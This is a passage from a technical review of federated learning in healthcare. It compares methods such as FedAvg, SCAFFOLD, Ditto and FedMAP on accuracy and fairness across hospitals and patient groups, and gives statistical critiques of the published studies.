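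Suppose the model flags 90% of sick younger patients and 70% of sick older ones, and 20% of healthy patients in both groups. If half of the patients are sick, the best solution leaves the older group's flags unchanged. Among younger patients, it randomly keeps 77% of the flags and adds flags to 6% of the unflagged patients. Both groups then have rates of 70% and 20%, but no older patient is better off, and two younger patients with identical records can get different results.

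The other version freezes all of the network except its last layer and retrains that layer with a loss that includes the gap.

Zhou and Goel tested both on 15,766 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They divided the ECGs randomly but unevenly among four sites. The model classifies each recording as normal or abnormal, and the two groups are patients over 60 and the rest. The table gives results for the most uneven division, with balanced accuracy followed by the equalised odds difference.

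| Site | FedAvg | Corrected outputs | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0 / 33.4 | 64.2 / 7.4 | 77.1 / 30.8 |
| 2 | 81.0 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 7.4 | 80.9 / 40.7 |
| 3 | 73.4 / 34.9 | 58.1 / 2.1 | 80.6 / 26.7 |
| 4 | 85.8 / 17.2 | 80.0 / 8.0 | 85.3 / 18.6 |
| Average | 79.0 / 34.2 | 68.4 / 4.4 | 80.3 / 29.9 |

Correcting the outputs cut the gap to between 2 and 8 points at every site but lowered balanced accuracy by 6 to 15 points. Nearly half of the gap remained at site 4, where it had been smallest. At site 3, the corrected model's balanced accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Retraining the last layer raised average balanced accuracy but left most of the gap, and widened it at sites 2 and 4.

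Part of the original gap may come from differences in patients' health rather than a defect in the model. In these data, 56% of the younger patients have a normal ECG, compared with 23% of those over 60. Pfohl and colleagues' point about groups that differ in health suggests that even the best possible model would probably have unequal error rates here. Forcing the rates to be equal would then add errors without fixing a fault in the model. Zhou and Goel leave it to hospitals, doctors and ethicists to decide whether a correction suits a given use.

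The gaps were much smaller on chest X-rays from the NIH collection. In the most uneven division, FedAvg's gap between men and women averaged 6.1 points, and the two corrections reduced it to 3.9 and 3.7 with almost no change in balanced accuracy. One site had a gap of only 1.3 points before any correction, but its balanced accuracy was 57.7%, so a model can have a small gap because it works badly for everyone.

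The correction needs enough patients of each group and outcome at every site. When Zhou and Goel divided criminal justice records even more unevenly, some sites had one person or none in a group, so they could not measure the gap there. Site 2 of the cardiac arrest study would have about 25 women with a good outcome in its training data, so the measured true positive rate for women would have a standard error of about 7 points. A correction based on those women would adjust partly for real bias and partly for chance variation. Zhou and Goel did not include a local-only model in their comparison, so their results don't show whether a hospital would do better to join the federation and then correct the model or to correct a model of its own.

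### Personalised models in intensive care

Personalisation also adapts the shared model to each site, but its goal is accuracy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Impact of Personalization on Fairness in Federated Learning for Healthcare*, tested whether it also narrows gaps between patient groups as a side effect. They used eICU, which holds intensive care records from 208 US hospitals, and kept the 42 hospitals with more than 100 deaths. They repeated the test on MIMIC-IV, whose records come from a single Boston hospital, by dividing them into 20 artificial sites. The task was to predict death in hospital from the first 24 or 48 hours of intensive care.

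Their personalised method was Ditto, which had given inconsistent results on skin images. With $\theta_k$ for site $k$'s own weights and $w$ for the shared ones, each site solves:

$$\min_{\theta_k} F_k(\theta_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta_k - w \rVert^2$$

Setting $\lambda$ to zero amounts to local-only training, while a very large $\lambda$ effectively gives the shared model. The table gives results for the 24-hour prediction, with equalised odds differences averaged over sites.

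| Data and measure | Local-only | FedAvg | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU: AUC | 77.9 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| eICU: gap by race | 69.4 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| eICU: gap by sex | 18.9 | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| eICU: gap by age | 26.7 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| MIMIC-IV: AUC | 75.3 | 83.7 | 82.9 |
| MIMIC-IV: gap by race | 54.7 | 42.0 | 47.8 |
| MIMIC-IV: gap by sex | 11.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| MIMIC-IV: gap by age | 13.5 | 10.9 | 12.0 |

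FedAvg raised the AUC and narrowed every gap compared with local-only training, unlike in the cardiac arrest study. This is likely because Wang and colleagues trained neural networks on about 100 measurements recorded every hour, which is hard to do well with one hospital's patients. A poorly trained local model can have large gaps because its data included too few people from the smaller groups.

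Ditto did not improve fairness beyond FedAvg. On eICU its gaps did not differ significantly from FedAvg's, and on MIMIC-IV they were larger for race, sex and age, but not significantly. Wang and colleagues suggest that a personal model lies between the local and shared models and so inherits some of the local model's bias. Yang and colleagues found that personalised training alone could narrow the gaps at individual sites on census records, but this result suggests that their finding does not hold for every dataset.

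Wang and colleagues also report that personalisation helps the hospitals with the largest local-only gaps and can widen the gaps at those with the smallest. They base this on a strong correlation between a hospital's local-only gap and how much joining the federation reduces it. As with Chang and Shokri's sites, chance alone can produce this pattern, because the local-only gap is part of both quantities. Chance can strongly affect the race gaps because a hospital with 100 to 200 deaths has only 15 to 30 in its test set, spread over several racial groups, and the measure takes the largest difference between any two groups. The strong correlation disappeared when Wang and colleagues compared Ditto with FedAvg instead of local-only training.

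## Mortality and surgical complications in hospital records

Wang and colleagues' results do not show how much the averaging method matters, or how much the outcome of such a comparison depends on how researchers set it up. *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida, 2026) studies both questions on the same two databases, eICU and MIMIC-IV. Its models predict whether a patient will die in hospital, using information available after 24 hours: age, sex, race or ethnicity, a few details of the admission, and the results of 11 blood tests.

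### Seven methods under the same rules

A site needed at least 100 deaths to take part. In eICU, 49 hospitals qualified. MIMIC-IV covers only one hospital, so its sites are 12 care units, such as the Emergency Department and the surgical intensive care unit.

| | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 49 hospitals | 12 care units |
| Hospital stays | 99,987 | 475,570 |
| Stays ending in death | 10.0% | 2.35% |
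| Lowest and highest share of deaths at a site | 5.3% and 17.5% | 0.3% and 20.3% |
| Largest site's share of stays | 5.5% | 78.7% |

Tertulino and colleagues used 70% of patients for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and pooled the test patients from all sites into one shared test set. They repeated the whole study ten times, each time with a new random split, so their "±" values reflect the choice of test patients as well as randomness in training.

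Every method ran for 50 rounds, with three passes through the data in each. After each round, the server measured the shared model's area under the precision-recall curve on the validation patients, and the model with the highest value was then evaluated on the test set. This measure depends more than the AUC does on how well a model picks out rare deaths. Each method's own settings were also chosen by a search on validation patients, but only on one of the ten divisions.

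FedAvg was the baseline among the seven methods. FedProx adds a penalty when a site's model moves away from the shared one. FedAdagrad, FedAdam and FedYogi keep local training unchanged, but the server adjusts its step size for each weight. FedCluster groups the sites by the direction of their updates and averages only the updates from the largest group. SCAFFOLD corrects every local training step for client drift.

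### How SCAFFOLD corrects for drift

Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, showed that drift can move FedAvg towards the wrong model even when every site takes part in every round. For example, two hospitals of equal size might train a model with a single weight $w$. Hospital A's loss has slope $w$ and is lowest at $w = 0$, while Hospital B's has slope $3(w-1)$ and is lowest at $w = 1$. The average loss is lowest at $w = 0.75$, where the two slopes cancel. If each hospital trains until its own loss is lowest, A returns 0 and B returns 1, and the server averages them to 0.5 in every round.

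SCAFFOLD adds two running estimates. Site $k$ keeps $c_k$, an estimate of the slope of the loss on its own patients, and the server keeps $c$, the average over all sites. A round runs like this:

1. The server sends the current weights $w_t$ and its estimate $c$ to the sites.
2. Each site trains as in FedAvg, but in every step it subtracts its own estimate and adds the server's: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\nabla \ell(w; b) - c_k + c)$.
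3. The site then updates $c_k$. It can calculate the slope at $w_t$ over all its patients, or it can save time by averaging the slopes from the steps it has just taken.
4. The site returns the changes in its weights and in $c_k$, and the server averages both.

All the estimates start at zero, so the first round is the same as FedAvg. Suppose the estimates are accurate and the shared weight is at the best value, 0.75. A's slope there is 0.75 and B's is −0.75, so $c$ is 0. A's corrected slope is 0.75 − 0.75 + 0 = 0, and B's is also 0, so neither hospital moves. If the shared weight is 0 instead, A's slope is 0 and B's is −3, so $c$ is −1.5. Both corrected slopes are then −1.5, so both hospitals take the same first step upwards, although A would not move using its own patients' data alone.

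The estimates become less accurate as a site's model moves away from $w_t$, and some sites take many steps. The Emergency Department takes more than 1,500 steps per round, while the surgical intensive care unit takes about six. The method also doubles the amount of data each site sends.

Tertulino and colleagues found SCAFFOLD hard to set up. When they combined it with Adam, the optimiser their other methods use for local training, the model collapsed within three rounds on MIMIC-IV. Adam rescales each weight's steps, which turned SCAFFOLD's correction into a constant push in one direction. SCAFFOLD worked with plain gradient descent, but its best step size was a hundred times larger on eICU than on MIMIC-IV. A common default step size lowered its AUC on eICU by 0.023, which would probably have put it last. Poor settings may also explain why SCAFFOLD did worse than local-only training on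 Chang and Shokri's income records.

### Accuracy on the shared test set

| Method | eICU: AUC | MIMIC-IV: AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.813 | 0.874 |
| FedProx | 0.815 | 0.877 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.819 | 0.886 |
| FedAdagrad | 0.812 | 0.878 |
| FedAdam | 0.810 | 0.876 |
| FedYogi | 0.810 | 0.876 |
| FedCluster | 0.812 | 0.867 |
| Pooled training | 0.818 | 0.888 |

SCAFFOLD had the highest AUC of the federated methods in all ten repeats on both databases, but its lead over FedAvg was only 0.006 on eICU and 0.012 on MIMIC-IV. When Tertulino and colleagues trained FedAvg with the same plain gradient descent as SCAFFOLD and a tuned step size, its AUC rose to 0.816 on eICU and 0.878 on MIMIC-IV. SCAFFOLD's drift correction therefore accounts for about 60% of its lead, and the change of optimiser accounts for the rest.

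On eICU, the AUCs of SCAFFOLD and pooled training differed by 0.001. The two still matched when the researchers added first-day measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure, which raised the AUC to 0.878. Keeping the records at 49 separate hospitals therefore had almost no effect on accuracy. The study did not include local-only models, so unlike Wang and colleagues' comparison, it cannot show whether a hospital gained by joining.

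Tertulino and colleagues conclude that the choice of method matters more when one site dominates the federation, because the methods differed by up to 0.019 on MIMIC-IV and 0.009 on eICU. Their check only partly supports this. When they split the Emergency Department at random into four sites, SCAFFOLD's lead over FedAvg hardly changed, at 0.010. But the department's patients still had most of the weight in the average, so the check tests the effect of a single site's size, not the effect of one kind of patient dominating.

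### Do the 49 hospitals really differ?

SCAFFOLD's AUC ranged from 0.772 to 0.871 across the hospitals' own test sets. Chance alone could produce all of this variation, so it is not necessarily a warning to a hospital choosing whether to use the model.

The typical eICU hospital has about 30 deaths among 330 test stays, so the AUC from a single train-test split has a standard error of about 0.05, slightly below the 0.06 calculated earlier for 20 deaths among 200 stays. If the true AUC were 0.819 at every hospital, the highest and lowest of the 49 hospitals' results from a single split would usually be about 0.2 apart. Averaging over ten splits roughly halves the error, since each split tests a partly different set of patients. The expected gap between the highest and lowest results is then about 0.11, slightly wider than the 0.099 that Tertulino and colleagues found.

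The eICU results therefore show no sign that the model works better at some hospitals than at others, even though mortality varies threefold between them. True differences of one or two hundredths could still exist, because the test sets are too small to detect them.

The care units in MIMIC-IV do seem to differ. The AUC was 0.776 in the surgical intensive care unit and 0.893 on a medicine ward, a gap that chance would not easily produce over ten repeats. The mix of patients may be the reason. Nearly everyone in intensive care is seriously ill, while a ward has both patients who are almost certain to survive and patients close to death, which makes its patients easier to rank by risk.

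Tertulino and colleagues also let each site continue training the finished model for one pass through its own data. On eICU this added at most 0.002 to the AUC of any method. On MIMIC-IV it added 0.010 to 0.024 for six methods and 0.003 for SCAFFOLD, after which all seven were within 0.006 of each other. Local training can apparently make up for a weaker averaging method when one site dominates.

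At the skin centres, a plain shared model often did worse than local-only training. The eICU result suggests that its hospitals, by contrast, don't need their own versions of the model, but this evidence is weak. The typical eICU hospital has 1,168 training stays, so one pass in batches of 512 is only three training steps, which can hardly change a model. Longer local training might have helped some hospitals or harmed them.

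### Age, race and sex

The table gives the AUC for SCAFFOLD and then FedAvg, with the average number of deaths in the test set.

| Patients | eICU: deaths | eICU: AUC | MIMIC-IV: deaths | MIMIC-IV: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 934 | 0.816 / 0.810 | 1,031 | 0.887 / 0.876 |
| Men | 1,060 | 0.822 / 0.815 | 1,204 | 0.884 / 0.871 |
| Under 65 | 684 | 0.839 / 0.833 | 780 | 0.908 / 0.894 |
| 65 or over | 1,311 | 0.788 / 0.781 | 1,455 | 0.837 / 0.821 |
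| White | 1,545 | 0.818 / 0.815 | 1,413 | 0.871 / 0.860 |
| Black | 225 | 0.815 / 0.807 | 222 | 0.882 / 0.867 |
| Hispanic | 79 | 0.828 / 0.817 | 66 | 0.906 / 0.853 |
| Asian | 35 | 0.800 / 0.791 | 85 | 0.847 / 0.831 |
| Other or unknown | 110 | 0.846 / 0.837 | 450 | 0.910 / 0.901 |

SCAFFOLD had a higher AUC than FedAvg for every group. The largest gain, 0.053 for Hispanic patients in MIMIC-IV, is based on 66 deaths. AUC was almost the same for women and men on both databases.

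On eICU, the AUC ranged from 0.800 for Asian patients to 0.846 for patients whose race was "other or unknown". The AUC for Asian patients is based on 35 deaths and has a standard error of about 0.05 on one division, so the whole range could be due to chance. The AUCs for White and Black patients, the named groups with the most deaths, differed by 0.003.

The age gap in AUC is real, at 0.051 on eICU and 0.071 on MIMIC-IV, with a standard error on eICU of about 0.012 even for a single division of the data. But a lower AUC among older patients doesn't necessarily mean the model treats them unfairly. Pfohl and colleagues' point about accuracy also applies to AUC, which depends on how much risk varies within a group. If half the younger patients have a 2% risk of dying and half have an 18% risk, the best possible AUC among them is 0.72. If half the older patients have a 10% risk and half have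 a 20% risk, it is 0.60.

Age is also one of the strongest predictors of death. Among adults under 65, a model can rank many pairs of patients correctly just by placing a 30-year-old's risk below a 60-year-old's. Older patients more often have several illnesses and a substantial risk of death, so fewer pairs are easy to rank.

Two further checks could reveal unfairness. One is whether predictions are calibrated for older patients, so that about 20 of every 100 with a predicted risk of 20% die. The other is whether a different model trained on the same records would rank older patients by risk more accurately. Tertulino and colleagues report AUCs by group, but they give calibration only for the whole shared test set and don't compare the groups' results with those from pooled training.

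Calibration matters here because training gave each death up to 20 times the weight of a survivor, which made the models overestimate risk. Platt scaling corrected this by fitting two numbers on the validation patients to turn the models' scores into realistic risks, without changing how patients ranked. The average calibration error on eICU fell from about 0.27 to 0.006. However, every hospital got the same two numbers, so the correction may be right on average but still wrong for the hospital where 5% of patients die or the one where 17.5% do.

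### The last round or the best round

On MIMIC-IV, the choice of which training round's model to use affected the results more than the choice of method. FedAvg reached its best validation result after about seven rounds and then got steadily worse. Using its model from round 50 instead lowered its AUC by 0.084, more than four times the 0.019 gap between the best and worst methods. FedProx's AUC fell by 0.070, and the other methods' by less than 0.013. On eICU, the choice of round hardly mattered because every method was still improving after round 40.

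The choice of training round affects any comparison between a federated model and a hospital's own. Researchers usually stop local-only training when validation results stop improving. If they then use the federated model from its last round, they compare a local model at its best with a federated model that may be long past its best. Suppose a hospital's own model has an AUC of 0.85. Joining would appear to raise the AUC by 0.024 if researchers used FedAvg's best round on MIMIC-IV (0.874), but to lower it by about 0.06 if they used the last round (about 0.79).

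Published studies have biased the comparison between federated and pooled models in both directions. Tertulino and colleagues list nine earlier studies of federated prediction from health records. One of them compared six averaging methods on 20 eICU hospitals. It used the federated models from the last round but the pooled model from its best validation epoch, which can make the federated models look worse by comparison. Another chose the round with the best results on the test patients, which makes a federated model look better than it is.

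An earlier benchmark by the lead researcher, *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (Tertulino, 2025), shows how much such choices can change a conclusion. It used the five largest care units in MIMIC-IV and results from the last training round. Among the federated methods, FedProx had the highest AUC (0.897) and FedAvg the lowest (0.857), while pooled training reached 0.929. When the new study used the same five units but took the best round, FedProx had 0.885 and FedAvg 0.882, which reduced FedProx's lead from 0.040 to 0.003. Over the 12 units, SCAFFOLD was only 0.002 below pooled training.

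The earlier benchmark differed in two other ways that the new study tested separately:

- **Information from the future.** It used the number of diagnosis and procedure codes in each patient's record, which hospitals assign at discharge. Adding these counts to a pooled model raised its AUC by 0.038, but a doctor would not have them after 24 hours.
- **Artificial deaths.** Each site created artificial patients who died by interpolating between real ones, a technique called SMOTE. This lowered the AUC of every method on both databases, by 0.051 on average on MIMIC-IV. One unit had 119 real deaths in its training data and added more than 34,000 artificial ones.

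Artificial deaths also distorted the predicted risks. FedAdagrad still had an AUC of 0.820 on MIMIC-IV, but at a 50% cut-off it predicted death for 84% of the test patients, and only about 3% of those patients died.

On MIMIC-IV, most of the validation patients come from the Emergency Department, so the rule of taking the best round may favor a round that does not suit a small unit. To calculate the area under the precision-recall curve, the server also needs the patients' scores, or at least histograms of them, which hospitals in a real federation would have to agree to share.

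### Surgical complications at two Florida hospitals

Unlike the mortality study, Ren, Park and colleagues (2025) include local-only models in *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*. They predicted nine complications of major surgery at two University of Florida hospitals, with 79,850 operations in Gainesville and 28,636 in Jacksonville. African American patients make up 14% of Gainesville's training data and 35% of Jacksonville's. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, covers 16% and 40% of patients respectively, and the average ages are 57 and 52. Ren and colleagues trained on earlier operations and tested on later ones, as a hospital would in practice.

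The table gives AUCs for models that use only what the hospital knows before the operation. The federated model is SCAFFOLD.

| Complication | Gainesville: local-only | Gainesville: federated | Gainesville: pooled | Jacksonville: local-only | Jacksonville: federated | Jacksonville: pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care over 48 hours | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Sepsis | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
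| Heart and circulation | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Blood clots in veins | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Ventilation over 48 hours | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Delirium and other neurological | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Wound | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
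| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Joining the federation changed little for either hospital. In Jacksonville the federated model was better for four complications, worse for four and equal for one. The only statistically significant differences there were a gain of 0.03 for wound complications and a loss of 0.02 for long intensive care stays.

Each hospital's model did worse at the other hospital. Gainesville's model predicted long intensive care stays in Jacksonville with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.89 for Jacksonville's own model. Ren and colleagues traced much of this difference to record keeping. The code for the main surgical procedure, an important predictor, is missing for 36% of Jacksonville's operations and 5% of Gainesville's. Without this information, a reader might have attributed the difference to patients' race or income.

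Jacksonville has 26% of the training operations and therefore the same share of the weight in the average. To test whether this held it back, Ren and colleagues discarded Gainesville operations until the two hospitals had equal numbers. Jacksonville's AUC for long intensive care stays rose from 0.87 to 0.89, matching its own model, while Gainesville's results got clearly worse. They conclude that balancing the hospitals is inadvisable. But the test both gave Jacksonville more weight and removed almost two-thirds of Gainesville's training data, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Raising Jacksonville's weight while keeping all the data would have separated the two effects.

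Ren and colleagues tested for differences in AUC between patient groups across the nine complications at each hospital:

- **Sex.** The AUCs of women and men differed significantly for sepsis, heart complications and blood clots at both hospitals, and for kidney injury and death in Jacksonville only.
- **Race.** African American patients and all others differed significantly for death at both hospitals and for sepsis in Gainesville only.
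- **Age.** Patients over 65 and younger ones differed substantially, and more so in Gainesville.

Eight of 18 comparisons by sex were significant, as were 3 of 18 by race. The main article does not report the size of these differences or which group the models served better. Jacksonville has about a third as many test operations as Gainesville, so a difference of the same size is less likely to be significant there.

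The patterns were similar for the federated and pooled models, so keeping the records apart probably doesn't cause the gaps. The article doesn't describe the local-only models' results by group, which would be needed to tell whether joining the federation widened or narrowed the gaps.

### Five Florida institutions

*Federated Learning with Multi-Partner OneFlorida+ Consortium Data for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* (Ren, Vemuri and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 494,163 operations at five institutions. Three trained the models and two served only for testing. Hispanic patients make up 44% of the training patients at institution 4, 5% at institution 3 and 1% at institution 6. The table gives AUCs on each training institution's own later patients.

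| Institution and outcome | Local-only | FedAvg | SCAFFOLD | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: intensive care | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 4: intensive care | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 6: intensive care | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 3: death | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 4: death | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 6: death | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

Predictions of intensive care differ widely between institutions, with SCAFFOLD scoring 0.94 at institution 4 and 0.79 at institution 6. Chance is an unlikely cause because each institution has thousands of test operations. Federated training didn't create the gap either, since models trained only on each institution's own data have the same gap, scoring 0.95 and 0.80.

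Patient mix may be part of the reason, but the recorded outcome rates also differ suspiciously. Institution 4 recorded intensive care after 2% of its training operations and death after 0.1%, compared with 15% and 2% at institution 3. Ren and colleagues identified intensive care from diagnosis and procedure codes, so an institution that seldom enters those codes will seem to have few intensive care patients. If coding habits vary with the type of operation, a model can reach a high AUC by learning them.

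A model with an AUC of 0.96 can still be of little practical use when deaths are rare. Institution 4 had 62 deaths among 66,499 test operations. At the study's cut-off, the model flagged 94% of the patients who died but also about 15% of those who survived, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged patients died.

Joining the federation lowered institution 3's AUC on both outcomes in the table, by 0.02 with SCAFFOLD and by 0.03 to 0.04 with FedAvg. SCAFFOLD's AUC was 0.01 higher than the local model's on the two outcomes not shown, ventilation and kidney injury. When each institution retrained the last layer with the surgeon's identity as an extra input, institution 3's AUC for intensive care returned to 0.87. The experiment can't separate the effect of the surgeon's identity from that of retraining on local patients.

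Pooled training did surprisingly poorly at predicting deaths at institution 4, where its AUC of 0.89 was 0.07 below SCAFFOLD's and 0.06 below that of the institution's own model. Differences in coding could make one pooled model hard to train, or the researchers may have trained it less well than the others. Either way, the pooled model is a poor baseline for judging how much accuracy federated training loses. *Multicenter Privacy‐Preserving Federated Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium and Acute Kidney Injury*, a smaller study of 7,216 surgical patients aged 65 or over at five centres, found statistically similar AUCs for federated and pooled models, at about 0.73 for delirium and 0.78 for kidney injury in internal tests.

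### High accuracy with a wide spread

None of these studies chose its method for how evenly it served the hospitals, but Rhea Zhou did in a 2026 conference abstract that introduces CHiP-FL and tests it on eICU. CHiP-FL groups hospitals that are similar in size, share of patients with the outcome, missing data and average measurements. Each hospital trains its own model, with penalties for moving away from its group's model and from the whole federation's model. A small hospital can therefore learn mostly from hospitals like itself.

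FedProx had the highest overall AUC, about 0.933, but also the largest spread between hospitals, 0.062. The abstract calls this spread a variance, but it must be a standard deviation, because a variance that large would require almost every hospital to have an AUC of 0 or 1. CHiP-FL had a lower AUC, about 0.903, but its "size bias", a measure of the difference between large and small hospitals, had a magnitude of 0.002, compared with 0.032 for FedProx.

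Zhou interprets this as a trade-off between fairness and efficiency. The abstract doesn't give the number of hospitals or test patients, so some of the spread may be due to chance, as the range over the 49 hospitals may be. It also doesn't report how the worst-served hospitals did under FedProx. If the hospitals' AUCs followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0.933 and a standard deviation of 0.062, the lowest tenth would average about 0.82, and the best hospital in that tenth would have an AUC of about 0.85. CHiP-FL's figure for the worst tenth is 0.84, between the two. The small hospitals may therefore have gained little, and the gap may have closed mainly because the model became worse for the large ones.

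## Which hospitals gain from joining

Federated training at 25 centres in England, by contrast, narrowed the gap between sites and improved the model at almost every site. Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026), in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, trained models to detect iron deficiency from a full blood count, a routine test that counts and measures blood cells. They defined iron deficiency as less than 15 µg/L of ferritin, a protein that stores iron.

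The 54,446 samples come from 35,315 people in INTERVAL, a trial of how often people can safely give blood. The centres are real blood donation centres rather than hospitals, and the researchers simulated the federation on data they already held.

The mean AUC over the centres was 0.845 with local-only training and 0.872 with FedMAP, a personalised method. The average gain was 0.027 (95% range 0.019 to 0.036). Of the 25 centres, 24 gained, and the other, which had the highest local-only AUC (0.898), lost slightly. The standard deviation between centres fell from 0.029 to 0.020. Median AUCs for the National Health Service (NHS) regions ranged from 0.759 to 0.876 with local-only training and from 0.844 to 0.909 with FedMAP.

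A single model trained on the pooled records also had a mean AUC of 0.872. The centres therefore gained from the extra data, with no sign that they needed separate models. This is plausible, since they all tested the same kind of volunteer in the same trial.

### How much regression to the mean explains

Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.74 between a centre's local-only AUC and its gain from joining, and concluded that the centres with the weakest models benefit most. Regression to the mean, a chance effect, could explain part of this pattern. It may also have inflated the fairness gains of the sites with the largest gaps.

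Let $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_F$ be the standard deviations of the local-only and FedMAP AUCs between centres, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two AUCs. The correlation between starting point and gain is then

$$r = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_F - \sigma_L}{\sqrt{\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_F^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_L\sigma_F}}.$$

If the two AUCs were uncorrelated ($\rho = 0$) and had equal spreads, $r$ would be −0.71. If they were uncorrelated but had the published spreads of 0.029 and 0.020, $r$ would be −0.82, which is stronger than the −0.74 that the researchers found. With the published spreads, no value of $\rho$ can bring $r$ closer to zero than about −0.72. The reported correlation therefore adds almost nothing to the finding that the spread fell.

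A standard remedy is to correlate the gain with the average of a centre's two AUCs. This correlation is zero when the two sets of AUCs are equally spread across centres. Here it is about −0.46, based on the published figures. With 25 centres, chance would rarely produce a correlation stronger than −0.40, so the weaker centres probably did gain more, but the relationship is much weaker than a correlation of −0.74 would indicate.

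One centre may account for much of the difference in spread between local-only training and FedMAP. A regional median of 0.759 implies that at least one centre's local-only AUC was that low, three standard deviations below the mean. Without that centre, the local-only spread would be about 0.023, only slightly above FedMAP's 0.020. Comparing each centre's gain with its sample size would be a better test of which centres gain, because sample size doesn't depend on how a model happened to score. Regression to the mean doesn't affect the average gain of 0.027, which is the study's most reliable result.

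### How FedMAP works

Zhang, Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues (2024), in *FedMAP*, treat the shared model as a *prior*, a starting belief about which weights are likely to suit a site. Each site then looks for the weights that are most probable given both the prior and its own patients. Statisticians call this a maximum a posteriori estimate, hence "MAP". A round runs like this:

1. The server sends the shared weights $\gamma$ to every site.
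2. Site $k$ trains its own weights $\theta_k$ to minimise $F_k(\theta) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert \theta - \gamma \rVert^2$, its average loss plus a penalty for moving away from the shared weights. The constant $\sigma$ sets how far a site can move.
3. The site calculates a weight $\omega_k = P(Z_k \mid \theta_k)\,\rho_\gamma(\theta_k)$. The first factor is the probability that its model gives to the outcomes of its own patients $Z_k$, and the second is the probability of its weights under the prior.
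4. The server averages the sites' models with these weights, $\gamma = \sum_k \omega_k \theta_k / \sum_k \omega_k$.

After training, each site uses its own model $\theta_k$. Ditto uses much the same penalty, so the main novelty is the averaging. A site gets more weight in the average if its model fits its own data well and stays near the shared model, whereas FedAvg weights sites by their number of patients.

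For example, suppose two sites have average losses of 0.2 and 0.5 and penalties of 0.1 each. Their weights are $e^{-0.3} = 0.74$ and $e^{-0.6} = 0.55$, so the first site gets 57% of the total weight, regardless of how many patients each site has. This calculation uses the average loss per patient, as in step 2. The formula in step 3, read literally, multiplies the probabilities of all patients, which would give practically all the weight to the site with the smaller total loss.

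In the original tests, five of the ten artificial sites had 85% of their samples in one class. Those five gained 7 to 15 points of accuracy over local-only training, while the five balanced sites gained at most 2.4. Later versions replace the simple penalty with one that a small neural network learns during training, so the penalty for moving away from the shared model can be larger in some directions than in others.

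### Hospital patients and blood donors

*Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues, 2026) tested FedMAP in a harder setting, where the sites' patients differed more. Amsterdam University Medical Centre (AUMC) and NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) trained a model together without moving their records, again to detect ferritin below 15 µg/L. A frozen network turned each blood count into 256 numbers, and the sites trained only a small classifier on top.

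NHSBT's data come from the INTERVAL trial, which tested every donor's ferritin. The donors were healthy, with a median age of 46 for men and 41 for women, and the trial excluded people with established anaemia. Most of those with low ferritin therefore had mild deficiency, which hardly shows in a blood count. At AUMC, patients were tested only if a doctor ordered it, to diagnose a deficiency, monitor treatment or rule out too much iron. Their median ages were 63 for men and 58 for women, many had inflammation, and those with low ferritin tended to have severe deficiency. In the training data, 2.8% of AUMC's samples and 19.5% of NHSBT's came from people with iron deficiency.

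| Method | AUMC: AUC | NHSBT: AUC | AUMC: balanced accuracy | NHSBT: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only | 0.9470 | 0.8558 | 0.896 | 0.734 |
| FedAvg | 0.9380 | 0.8432 | 0.844 | 0.772 |
| FedProx | 0.9446 | 0.8487 | 0.854 | 0.777 |
| FedMAP | 0.9594 | 0.8671 | 0.890 | 0.788 |

FedAvg lowered the AUC at both sites, and FedMAP raised it at both. Client drift is a better explanation for FedAvg's losses than the one Zhang and colleagues give. Each site made ten passes through its data per round, more than 1,000 training steps, and the two sites shared none of the five inputs that best separated deficient from healthy samples. Zhang and colleagues instead explain that FedAvg favours AUMC, which has 1.4 times as many training samples. AUMC does get about 59% of the weight although it has only about 17% of the iron-deficient samples, but a bias towards AUMC should have helped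 AUMC, and its AUC fell too.

FedMAP's weights may not be very different from FedAvg's. A model that knew only how common the deficiency is would have an average loss of 0.13 at AUMC and 0.49 at NHSBT, because rare outcomes are easier to predict on average. Weights based on those losses would give AUMC 59% of the weight, the same as FedAvg. The learned penalty also affects the weights, so the real share may differ. Still, the gain probably comes mostly from letting each site keep its own model. The study doesn't compare FedMAP with Ditto, or with a FedAvg model that each site trains further on its own data, and either comparison would show whether FedMAP's weights matter.

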